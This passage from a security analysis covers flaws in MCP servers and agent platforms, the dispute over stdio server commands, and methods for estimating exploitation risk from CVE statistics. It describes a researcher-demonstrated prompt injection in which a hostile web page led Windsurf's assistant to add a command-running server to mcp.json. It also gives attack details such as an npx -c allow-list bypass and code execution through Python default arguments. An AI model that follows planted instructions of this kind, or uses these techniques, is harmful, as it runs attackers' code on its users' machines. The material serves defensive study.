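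JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the domain against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. Anthropic's Git server had a similar gap, with a sound check in one place but not elsewhere. According to Mohiuddin, JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so it probably introduced the flaw when it added that feature.

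A public advisory supports the account of Google's flaw and credits Mohiuddin with the report. The details of the other flaws come largely from Mohiuddin himself. In May he predicted that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently, and the five fixes fit that prediction. The fixes can't show how common the mistake is without a count of the servers he examined and found sound. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, have unresolved findings.

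## Attacks on agent platforms and the dispute over configured commands

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far, but criminals also have good reason to target agent platforms, the web applications in which people build assistants and connect them to tools. A platform is often reachable from the internet, stores access keys for other services and can start new MCP servers on request. In April 2026, this last ability led to a public dispute about who is responsible when a stranger chooses the command that starts a server.

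### From a flaw to a compromise

A flaw exists if the code permits an attack, whether or not anyone has tried one. A demonstration shows that a researcher could exploit the flaw under certain conditions. An observed attempt is a hostile request that someone has recorded. In a successful compromise, the attacker ran code, or read or changed data, without permission.

Server logs mostly record attempted attacks. SANS Internet Storm Center, which studies attack traffic, describes a server that received repeated requests for `/v1/models` and `/api/tags`, addresses where programs that run language models list the models they offer. The server had neither address, so the scanners were evidently searching many machines for an unprotected model. The server also received an older kind of probe, an SSRF attempt aimed at a cloud metadata service. The log shows that strangers search the internet for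 AI software, but it does not show that they broke into anything.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the best-known official record of attacks, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that someone has exploited it, and users can take a clear step against it, such as installing an update. Scanning and researchers' demonstrations do not count as exploitation, but a failed attack can, for instance if the attacker tried to run code on a machine that turned out not to be vulnerable. An entry is therefore good evidence that attackers use a flaw, but it does not prove that anyone suffered harm. CISA can't list a flaw without a CVE number, even if attackers use it often.

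### How a configured command starts a server

Before a client can launch a local MCP server, it needs to know which program to run. The developer supplies a command and a list of arguments, here for the invented notes server:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["notes_server.py"])
```

Anthropic's software development kit (SDK) for MCP starts this program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kit runs whatever program the command names without first checking that it is an MCP server. If the command is `touch` and the argument is `/tmp/example`, the operating system creates the file, and the user sees an error only afterwards, when the kit receives no valid reply.

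This does no harm while the developer writes both values. Some platforms instead take them from a web form:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

Anyone who can submit the form can then run programs on the platform's server. An argument array protected the package lookup tool from injected semicolons, but it doesn't help here because the attacker, rather than the developer, chooses which program to run.

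The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they initially blamed a LangChain package that GPT Researcher used, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's kit.

### What the researchers demonstrated

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 17 affected products, three of them unnamed. In most, a user could enter a command through a settings page or a network request. The products differ in who could do so:

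| Product | Who could supply the command | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 |
| Bisheng | Anyone who registered an account | CVE-2026-33224 |
| Letta | A logged-in user who altered a request | None assigned |
| Langflow | Anyone who could reach the server | None assigned |
| GPT Researcher | The author of a web page that the user visited | CVE-2025-65720 |
| Windsurf | The author of a web page that the assistant read | CVE-2026-30615 |

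The advisory also gives Jaaz its own number, CVE-2026-30616, which corrects the duplicate in the company's shorter list.

The strongest evidence comes from six live platforms on which OX Security ran commands. One was Letta, a service for building agents that remember earlier conversations. Its settings page offered only network connections to MCP servers, but its source code also accepted stdio connections. The researchers logged in, intercepted the request that the page sent when they tested a connection, and replaced the network settings with a command, which Letta's production server ran. The same method worked on DocsGPT, and both companies have since repaired their own sites.

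The technical account of the research describes command execution on six platforms. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, claims that the researchers took over thousands of public servers, but finding thousands of servers that look vulnerable is much easier than breaking into them.

The researchers also submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious MCP server to 11 registries, and nine accepted it. This is worrying, but the danger is different, because a malicious local server can do harm without any flaw in the client.

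### The estimate of 200,000 instances

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total, but does not explain how the second number was derived from the first. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the company extrapolated from the servers it found on public addresses. The same article later makes the much stronger claim that the company "documented" 200,000 servers.

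flyingpenguin gives the public count as 7,374, from Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The extrapolation then implies that only about one vulnerable instance in 27 is public:

```
200,000 / 7,374 ≈ 27
```

Any error in that ratio carries straight through to the total. If one in five were public, the total would be about 37,000.

It is also unclear what the 7,374 have in common. An internet scan can't detect a stdio server, which doesn't listen on the network. It can find a platform that can start such servers, but whether a stranger can choose the command depends on the platform's code and login settings. Testing this would mean running a command on each machine, which would be illegal in most countries without the owner's permission.

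Another scan, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, found 12,520 services that responded using MCP at 8,758 addresses, including 177 at a single address. These are network servers, and a response does not indicate a vulnerability. The two scans found similar totals but measured different populations, so neither confirms the other.

The figure of 150 million downloads is an even weaker measure of how many systems are at risk. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another library for building servers, for a total of 152 million. Installing a package that depends on the kit can also download the kit, so one installation may count twice. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* adds that automated builds and mirror sites inflate such counts. The 200,000 figure is best read as a guess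 at how widely people use the software, not as a count of servers that a stranger could take over.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic declined to change how the kit starts servers. Its exact reasoning is hard to establish because most of its statements came out through the company criticising it. VentureBeat reports that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected", and that it did not answer a request for comment. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing security product, quotes a longer reply in which Anthropic calls the design "a secure default".

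ITPro quotes a third statement, in which Anthropic says the issue is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This seems to refer to coding assistants, which usually ask permission before editing their own settings file. It doesn't address the complaint about web platforms, where an attacker submits a form and no permission prompt appears.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kit does not protect a client and a stdio server from each other, because a client already controls the process it starts and a server already runs code on the machine. The policy also warns that the stdio transport is not a sandbox. The project's security guidance calls the transport "not inherently vulnerable", but requires any application that offers one-click installation of a local server to show the user the complete command and get their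 approval before running it.

According to VentureBeat, this position assumes that anyone who can write the configuration is entitled to run commands on that machine. The transport exists to launch local programs. If the protocol restricted which ones, the transport would either no longer serve its purpose or move the danger into the programs it could still launch. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP gave similar answers about their own packages.

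Nine days after the researchers first made contact in January 2026, Anthropic updated its security file to advise using stdio adapters with caution. The researchers said this change fixed nothing.

### The owner's command and the stranger's

Anthropic's argument holds when only the owner sets the command, provided that the settings file is as hard for an attacker to change as the rest of the owner's account. If the owner edits Claude Desktop's settings file so that it starts the notes server, the kit runs a program that the owner could have started from a terminal with the same privileges. Blocking the command would protect nobody. But if a file tool can write to the settings file, an attacker can use it to plant a command that runs later, as Cyata did with Git's filters.

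If a platform lets strangers set the command, it can no longer assume that whoever writes the configuration is trusted. A person who registers a free account has no right to run programs on the operator's server. Letting them do so is an ordinary and severe vulnerability in the platform, even if the kit's behaviour is described as expected.

But the kit receives the same two values in both cases. Only the platform's code can identify who is making the request and what that person is allowed to do, so the check has to be there. That is a good reason to issue a CVE for LiteLLM or Bisheng. It doesn't support OX Security's claim that every developer who builds on Anthropic's kit inherits the exposure, because a stranger can't change a command that the developer has written into the program.

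The criticism of the kit's design is stronger. More than a dozen products passed outside input to the same function, and the name `StdioServerParameters` gives no indication that using it leads to a program being run. OX Security suggested a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which a developer would have to turn on before using a command from outside. The setting would not check the command, but it would make the danger obvious to the developer and to anyone who reviewed the code, with little inconvenience to people who use fixed commands.

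### Flowise and the limits of an allow-list

The researchers also wanted the kit to allow only approved commands. Flowise, a visual builder for model applications, had already tried something similar. It accepted only a few programs, including `python`, `npm` and `npx`, and stripped special characters from the input. `npx` runs JavaScript packages, but its `-c` option runs any command line that follows:

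```json
{"command": "npx", "args": ["-c", "touch /tmp/example"]}
```

In CVE-2026-40933, Flowise approved the program's name, and `npx` then ran the command. Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had the same flaw, and its developers responded by warning users.

OX Security concludes that filters written by individual developers are not enough when the underlying kit can start any program. The same test is also evidence against an allow-list in the kit, which would have the same problem with the same programs. Forbidding `-c` wouldn't help much either, because `npx` normally fetches and runs packages, and an attacker can publish one.

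A safer platform lets users choose from commands that its operator has written in advance, including their arguments. The researchers also recommend this, and platforms can do it without any change to MCP.

Flowise has released a patch, according to Patch Day Alert. OX Security's advisory lists the vulnerable versions as those "above" 3.1.0, which may be a mistake for "below", so operators should check the version number in Flowise's own release notes.

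### A web page that changed the settings file

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, is the only product in the advisory where prompt injection led to a CVE. Its assistant could write to `mcp.json`, the file that lists the MCP servers to start. In the demonstration, the victim visited a hostile website and copied what looked like a useful prompt. When Windsurf fetched the site, the site returned different content containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant added a new server to `mcp.json`, and Windsurf ran that server's command without asking the user.

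OX Security calls this a zero-click attack. The victim did have to visit the site and copy the prompt, but did not have to approve the file change or the command, the two points at which a careful user could have stopped the attack.

The researchers found the same weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but each prompted the user at least once before changing the file. The vendors did not accept this as a vulnerability, because the user had given permission. But a user who approves "edit mcp.json" without seeing the new command has not knowingly agreed to run a program.

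A program that runs commands from a file it lets others edit is unsafe with or without a language model. This attack exploited that old problem in a new way that required no access to the developer's machine.

### Langflow

Langflow has a longer record than the other platforms, and attackers have used at least one of its flaws. CVE-2025-3248, which became public in April 2025, was in an endpoint that checked whether a user's Python code was valid. The endpoint required no login, and its check executed the definitions of functions in the code. Python evaluates a function's default values when it reads the definition, even if nothing ever calls the function:

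```python
def example(x=open("/tmp/example", "w")):
    pass
```

Merely defining this function creates a file. An attacker could put any other expression in the same place.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 5 May 2025, about four weeks after the CVE record appeared. In June, Trend Micro reported that attackers were exploiting it to install Flodrix, malware that adds a computer to a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. The attackers sent their code straight to the endpoint, so they did not need to manipulate a model.

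Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by putting the endpoint behind a login. But on 11 January 2026, OX Security reported that a Langflow server would issue a session token to anyone who requested `/api/v1/auto_login`. With the token, they could add an MCP server whose command Langflow then ran. OX Security received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Although Langflow is meant for local use, OX Security found 915 reachable instances on Shodan. That count doesn't show whether any of them were tested or compromised.

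More fixes followed that summer. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* describes weak validation of commands and settings, gaps in login checks, and unsafe file handling. One flaw, CVE-2026-17625, let a logged-in attacker run commands. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* lists five more flaws, including CVE-2026-9077, which allowed a bypass of the rule that only the local machine could create MCP server configurations. It recommends installing version 1.11.0 or later.

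On 28 August, IBM (2026) announced a further vulnerability, a code injection flaw that affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.11.2. It scored 8.8 under CVSS version 3, and an attacker needed only an ordinary account to exploit it. Version 1.11.3 fixes it.

Langflow is hard to secure because running Python is part of its purpose. Users can write their own components, so running code is a flaw only when the operator meant to forbid that code. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* describes logged-in users who got past the scanning and validation of such code. A related bulletin, IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation*, covers ways around the same restrictions, along with a path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-8183. An operator who lets users write components should assume that some users will eventually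 get past the checks, and should run Langflow in a sandbox that holds no keys those users are not allowed to use.

### Which route real attacks took

The confirmed attacks on Langflow and the probes in the server log both came directly over the network. They fit the usual pattern of attacks on web applications, where an attacker can scan for a known product with little effort and send each copy the same request.

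Less is publicly known about whether attackers have used the flaws in the stdio dispute. OX Security's advisory describes what an attacker could do with them but reports no real attacks. The Langflow and Letta findings had no CVE number when the researchers published them, so CISA could not have listed them even if attackers were using them.

The prompt injection attack on Windsurf was a researcher's demonstration. It is not known whether a real attacker has used prompt injection to reach a classic flaw in a tool. The known attacks on Langflow don't resolve this, because direct attacks and prompt injections leave very different traces. A direct attack leaves a strange request from an unfamiliar address in the server's log. After a prompt injection, the hostile call comes from the user's application, under the user's login, and contains no record of where its arguments came from. An investigator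 with only the server's log could easily mistake the call for an error by the user or the model. To identify the attack, the investigator would also need the documents and web pages the model read before making the call.

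## Estimating risk from past rates when the attack route is new

Public records contain few if any attacks that reached a tool's flaw through planted text, so an operator can't estimate the risk by counting past cases. The usual substitute is a base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a comparable past population (the reference class). Decades of records cover the same kinds of flaw in web software, but they help estimate some parts of the risk better than others.

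### Splitting the risk into factors

For one tool over a fixed period, such as a year, a rough estimate of the expected loss is a product of five factors:

```
expected loss = P(the tool has a flaw)
              × P(an attacker can reach it, given a flaw)
              × P(someone tries, given reach)
              × P(the attempt succeeds, given a try)
              × loss from a success
```

| Factor | Past evidence that helps | What planted text changes |
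|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Scans and tests of similar code | Very little, since the code is the same |
| Reach | Counts of servers open to the network | Strangers can reach local programs through documents |
| Attempt | Records of exploited flaws | One document can target many users, and attempts leave few traces |
| Success | Tests that call tools directly | A model has to choose the tool and copy the hostile value |
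| Loss | Past breaches, and the privileges of the process | The model may pass stolen data to its other tools |

The note reader certainly had a flaw, but a stranger had almost no chance of reaching it while only the owner could supply a path. If the owner connects the program to a model that reads strangers' emails, that chance rises even though the code has not changed. The program's long history without an attack would then be a poor guide to its risk.

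Uncertainty about any one factor makes the expected loss uncertain too. If the chance of an attempt could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of 100, however well the operator knows the other factors. But a sandbox that cuts the loss from a successful attack by 90 per cent also cuts the expected loss by 90 per cent, whatever the other factors are. An operator can therefore often compare two protective measures without knowing the absolute risk.

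### Reference classes for the flaw itself

Past rates are most useful for the first factor. A tool handler opens files, starts programs and queries databases through the same functions as any other software, and the same fixes apply. Developers who forget to check a path in a web application will probably also forget to check it in an MCP server.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, reported rates for web applications in its 2021 *Top 10* list. On average, each injection weakness it tracked affected about 3 per cent of the applications tested for it, and the most common affected 19 per cent. The higher of VIPER-MCP's two rates for MCP servers, 4.0 per cent, is similar to OWASP's average. The similarity is reassuring but partly coincidental, because OWASP's figures cover each weakness separately and VIPER-MCP's covers three types of flaw together.

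WordPress plugins may be a closer match for MCP servers. Like many of these servers, they are small programs by independent authors that extend a larger application. The company Patchstack issues many of the plugins' CVE numbers. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that Patchstack published 3,219 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 1,828 in the same months of 2026. This 43 per cent drop is unlikely to mean that the plugins became that much safer in a year. The counts cannot be converted into a rate for use with MCP servers without the number of plugins that researchers examined each year.

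Users find and install MCP servers much as they do packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. But Kraishan points out that older package registries had a decade to develop safeguards such as signed releases and automated malware review, which the MCP registry largely lacks. Npm's record may therefore be a fair guide to how often MCP servers contain careless mistakes, but understate how often they are malicious.

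### Twenty servers

Suppose a user installs 20 servers, chosen independently at random from a population in which a share *p* have a flaw. The chance that all 20 are sound is (1 − *p*)²⁰, so:

```
P(at least one has a flaw) = 1 − (1 − p)^20

p = 0.27%:  1 − 0.9973^20 ≈ 5%
p = 4.0%:   1 − 0.96^20   ≈ 56%
```

Both values of *p* come from VIPER-MCP, the first from its large scan and the second from its comparison of six testing tools. If *p* is instead the stricter count from that comparison, 2.6 per cent, the result is about 41 per cent.

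The 5 and 56 per cent figures cover only the first factor, so neither is the chance of an attack. A user could have a flawed server for years without an attacker reaching it.

The calculation also treats 0.27 per cent as the share of servers with a flaw, although it is the number of flaws divided by the number of repositories. The two are equal only if each flawed server has one flaw. If some have several, fewer servers are affected and the result is below 5 per cent.

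Independence is a stronger assumption. Users often install several servers by the same developer, and developers copy code from the same examples. Shared code lowers the chance that a user has any flawed server, but raises the number of flawed servers when there is one. If 20 independent servers each have a 4 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 56 per cent. In the extreme case where all 20 are copies of one program, that chance is only 4 per cent, but if one is flawed, they all are. The expected number of flawed servers is 0.8 in both cases.

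### Updating a rate with new evidence

An operator who audits some servers can combine the results with a published rate. A common method is the gamma-Poisson model. Let λ be the average number of flaws per server. A gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* describes the operator's initial belief about λ, roughly as if the operator had already seen *a* flaws in *b* servers. The audit then finds *k* flaws in *n* servers. If flaws occur independently at a constant rate, *k* follows a Poisson distribution. Multiplying the two formulas, without the constants, gives:

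```
prior × evidence = λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)  ×  λ^k e^(−nλ)
                 = λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+n)λ)
```

The result is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* in place of *b*. The updated average rate is therefore:

```
(a + k) / (b + n)
```

Suppose an audit finds five flaws in 50 servers. The answer depends heavily on how much weight the operator gives the published rate:

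| Starting rate | Treated as | Updated rate, in flaws per 100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 106 flaws in 39,884 servers | 0.28 |
| 0.27% | 0.27 flaws in 100 servers | 3.5 |
| 4.0% | 4 flaws in 100 servers | 6.0 |

In the first row, the audit makes almost no difference, although it found one flaw for every ten servers. The large scan outweighs it because the calculation treats both as equally thorough searches of the same population. But many of the scanned repositories were abandoned or couldn't run. The second row keeps the published rate but gives it the weight of only 100 servers, so the operator's own evidence dominates. The figure of 100 is a judgement, and a careful operator would try several values.

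### When search effort changes

The formula also assumes that an audit finds every flaw. If it finds only a share *d* of them, checking *n* servers is worth only as much as checking *d* × *n* servers perfectly:

```
(a + k) / (b + d × n)
```

Suppose a scanner that finds 30 per cent of flaws checks 50 servers and finds none. If the starting data are four flaws in 100 servers, the uncorrected formula lowers the rate to 2.7 per 100, while the corrected one lowers it only to 3.5.

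A change in *d* can look like a change in the software. Suppose researchers examine 1,000 new servers each year and the true rate stays at 4 flaws per 100 servers. If they find 20 per cent of the flaws in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, the count rises from eight to 32. Without a correction for *d*, the estimated flaw rate would quadruple. Researchers can only estimate λ multiplied by *d* from the counts, so they have to measure *d* separately, for example by testing their method on servers with known flaws. Repeated searches of the same servers cause the opposite error. Once developers fix the flaws found in the first search, the second finds fewer, even though the flaws that both searches miss remain.

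New software further complicates the estimate. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the time from release to the first publicly known vulnerability in popular operating systems, servers and applications. It found that the length of this period, which it called the honeymoon, depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system and much less on the quality of the code. Code reused from older versions contributed heavily to the flaws found.

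The honeymoon effect is a reason to distrust a clean record in a new MCP server. However, MCP servers may have shorter honeymoons than the programs in the study. Although a researcher has to learn the protocol, a shell call that pastes in an argument looks the same as it did 20 years ago, and a scanner can find it on the day of release.

### What happened to the CVE forecasts

A change in search effort can quickly make past rates unreliable, as recent forecasts of CVE numbers show. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, predicts how many CVEs will appear each year. Its forecast for 2025 was off by 7.48 per cent, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. For 2026 it gave a median of 59,427 and a 90 per cent interval of 30,012 to 117,673. By 14 November that year, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's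 *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

The mid-year correction did not help much. The first four months of 2026 brought 20,293 CVEs, almost exactly in line with the published forecast, a third of whose yearly median is 19,809. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that disclosures through April were 46.3 per cent above the projected level, but Gamblin, a member of the forecasting team, measured that gap against a yearly baseline of 43,757 instead of the published median. The surge came after April, and Gamblin's revised model, based on data through April, projected 5,784 CVEs for October. The US database received nearly 17,500 that month, according to Yahoo Finance calculations in International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

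FIRST's wide interval was more reliable than its median. It still contained the mid-November count, but at October's pace the total would exceed the upper limit before the end of the year.

These numbers reflect changes in how people report and search for vulnerabilities. GitHub published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, partly because it was assigning CVE numbers to advisories it had already published. Gamblin concludes that the catalogue had expanded and that software had not suddenly become less secure. AI made a larger difference later in the year. KIberblick quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, who attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches.

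Even these totals leave out most of what automated searches find. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* credits Anthropic's Project Glasswing with more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but VulnCheck attributed only 442 CVEs to Anthropic by 9 November. Many of the programme's findings came from its partners, so the two figures count different things, but the gap is still very large. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Google's researchers say that AI-found flaws are also undercounted because of unpublished repairs to cloud services.

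Some CVEs may not describe vulnerabilities. Jericho (2026), in *what do 2025 cve numbers mean an intro*, notes that the Linux kernel team assigns CVE numbers widely because "any bug could be a security bug".

Individual AI products can attract just as much attention. A half-year tally by the Linux kernel developer gregkh lists 495 CVEs for OpenClaw, an AI agent platform, against 445 for Oracle and 284 for Apple. OpenClaw may have many flaws, but these counts don't show that it has more than all of Oracle's products. The same shifts in attention could skew Girnus and colleagues' forecast of MCP CVEs for 2026.

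### Programs that strangers could not reach before

Even with better flaw counts, old rates would be much less helpful for estimating the second factor, reach. A local program that ran whatever its owner typed usually didn't merit a vulnerability report, because the owner could run those commands anyway. Past records therefore contain few flaws in such programs, whose developers had little reason to check inputs. If a developer then offers the program as a tool, its handler may be less secure than a typical web application, whose author expected hostile visitors.

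Sun and colleagues designed VIPER-MCP's attacks for an attacker who never contacts the server and controls only text that the agent processes. In their view, this matches ordinary deployments, where MCP servers work behind a model application and do not face the internet. The number of servers exposed to the internet is therefore not an upper limit on the number that planted text could reach.

Malicious email attachments may be a useful reference class for this factor. Attackers have long sent them to people whose computers they could not reach directly. As with planted text, the attacker needs someone to open a document and can send the same one to thousands of people. But a person opening an attachment behaves differently from a model reading a document. A model update can also change the behaviour of every copy at once, so a success rate measured on one model may be badly out of date a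 few months later.

Tools can also be dangerous in combination, as Cyata showed with the Git and Filesystem servers. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of servers, from 10 pairs with five servers to 190 with 20. Most pairs are probably harmless, but a rate measured one server at a time can't show how many are dangerous. *Les Dissonances*, a study cited by Ananto and colleagues, examined how one tool's output can contaminate another's arguments. The attacker then needs only one tool that reads outside text and another with a flaw.

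### How often attackers use a known flaw

The nearest past rate for the third factor, an attempt, is the share of published flaws that attackers exploit. According to CyberScoop, VulnCheck found 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000 new ones in 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's 2026 figures. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives a count by Google's threat researchers, and NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) gives the number that the US agency CISA confirmed.

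| Who counted | Period | Exploited flaws | Share of published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 2025 | 422 | About 1% |
| VulnCheck | 2026, to mid-November | 1,363 | About 1.4% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | 0.23% |
| CISA | 2026, to early November | 283 | About 0.3% |

The shares differ by a factor of six, mainly because the organisations observe different attacks and require different evidence. VulnCheck's figure of 1,363 is the number of flaws it added to its catalogue during the year, some of which may be from earlier years.

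An operator who tracks only the percentage of flaws that are exploited can also miss a rise in their number. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, about 0.26 per cent of CVE.ICU's total for that year. The share for 2026 is similar, at 0.23 per cent, but the average number of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18 a month. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic.

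These shares are averages over all kinds of software. Attackers have more to gain from a flaw in a widely used product than from one in an MCP server with 50 users, so the rate for an obscure server may be much lower.

That protection depends partly on the cost of an attack. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that automatically exploits known vulnerabilities at an estimated cost of $1.50 per CVE. The system succeeded about as often on flaws with a low predicted chance of being attacked as on those with a high one. The unlikely targets were evidently no harder to exploit, so attackers may have ignored them for lack of interest. If attacks become this cheap for criminals too, obscurity will protect a server less than it has so far.

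### The exploit prediction score

The prediction model in that comparison was the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST developed to estimate the danger of each individual CVE. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A machine-learning model recalculates the scores daily from information such as the vendor, the flaw's age, its description, its CVSS metrics, online discussion and any public exploit code.

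If EPSS is accurate, over the next 30 days attackers will exploit about two in every 100 flaws with a score of 0.02. EPSS doesn't account for how a particular user has configured the software, so the score is not that user's chance of being attacked. It also doesn't estimate the harm from an attack.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announces a new version for 15 June 2026 and claims a 23 per cent improvement over the previous model. The company helped create EPSS, so independent tests matter, but they are difficult because exploited flaws are rare. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compares EPSS with CVSS on 38,368 CVEs from 2025, taken 30 days after publication. Only 40 counted as exploited in the period that followed, or about one in 960. A model that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would raise about 380 false alarms, nearly ten for each exploited CVE.

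The comparison also left out 92 flaws that CISA had already listed as exploited by the 30-day mark, more than twice the number it listed later. An operator who reviews scores once a month would be too late for most of the flaws that end up on CISA's list. For the first three months of 2026, the same method yielded 11 exploited flaws among 15,141. That is a lower rate than in 2025, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference.

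EPSS has two limits that matter particularly for tool handlers. It scores only flaws with a CVE number, which many flaws in MCP servers lack, and it is trained on observed exploitation. A low score for a flaw in a local server means it doesn't resemble those attackers are known to have used, but the score is weak evidence that nobody will reach the flaw through planted text.

Gamblin's test for which new CVEs need urgent attention is a sensible way to set priorities for ordinary software, but it too would probably miss the first attacks by a new route. It counts a flaw as urgent if CISA has listed it or its EPSS score is above 10 per cent. By that test, only 47 of the 7,773 CVEs that Gamblin expected from GitHub between May and December would be urgent.

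### Why silence is weak evidence

How much a lack of recorded attacks should reassure anyone depends on the share of attacks that leave a public record. Suppose the share is 1 per cent. If 100 attacks had taken place, the chance that none was recorded would be:

```
0.99^100 ≈ 37%
```

If 1 per cent of attacks leave a record and none is found, someone who began by thinking "no attacks" and "100 attacks" equally likely should now give "no attacks" a probability of about 73 per cent, a modest change from 50. If half of all attacks left a record, 100 attacks would almost certainly leave at least one, so finding none would nearly rule out that possibility. By the rule of three, finding no records is compatible with an expected number of recorded attacks of up to about three. At a recording rate of 1 per cent, that means up to about 300 actual attacks.

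The 1 per cent is invented, but the true share is probably low for prompt injection, which is hard to recognise in a server's log. NDTV also notes that signs of an attack often surface months later.

More people watch for direct attacks over the network. VulnCheck runs honeypots, decoy machines that record what attackers send. Clubic reports that one caught an attempt to exploit a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the controller's flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database. If a well-known network product has a published flaw and honeypots record no attempts to exploit it for months, that absence is fairly informative.

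A honeypot for planted text would be harder to run because it would need a model connected to vulnerable tools and a steady supply of documents from strangers.
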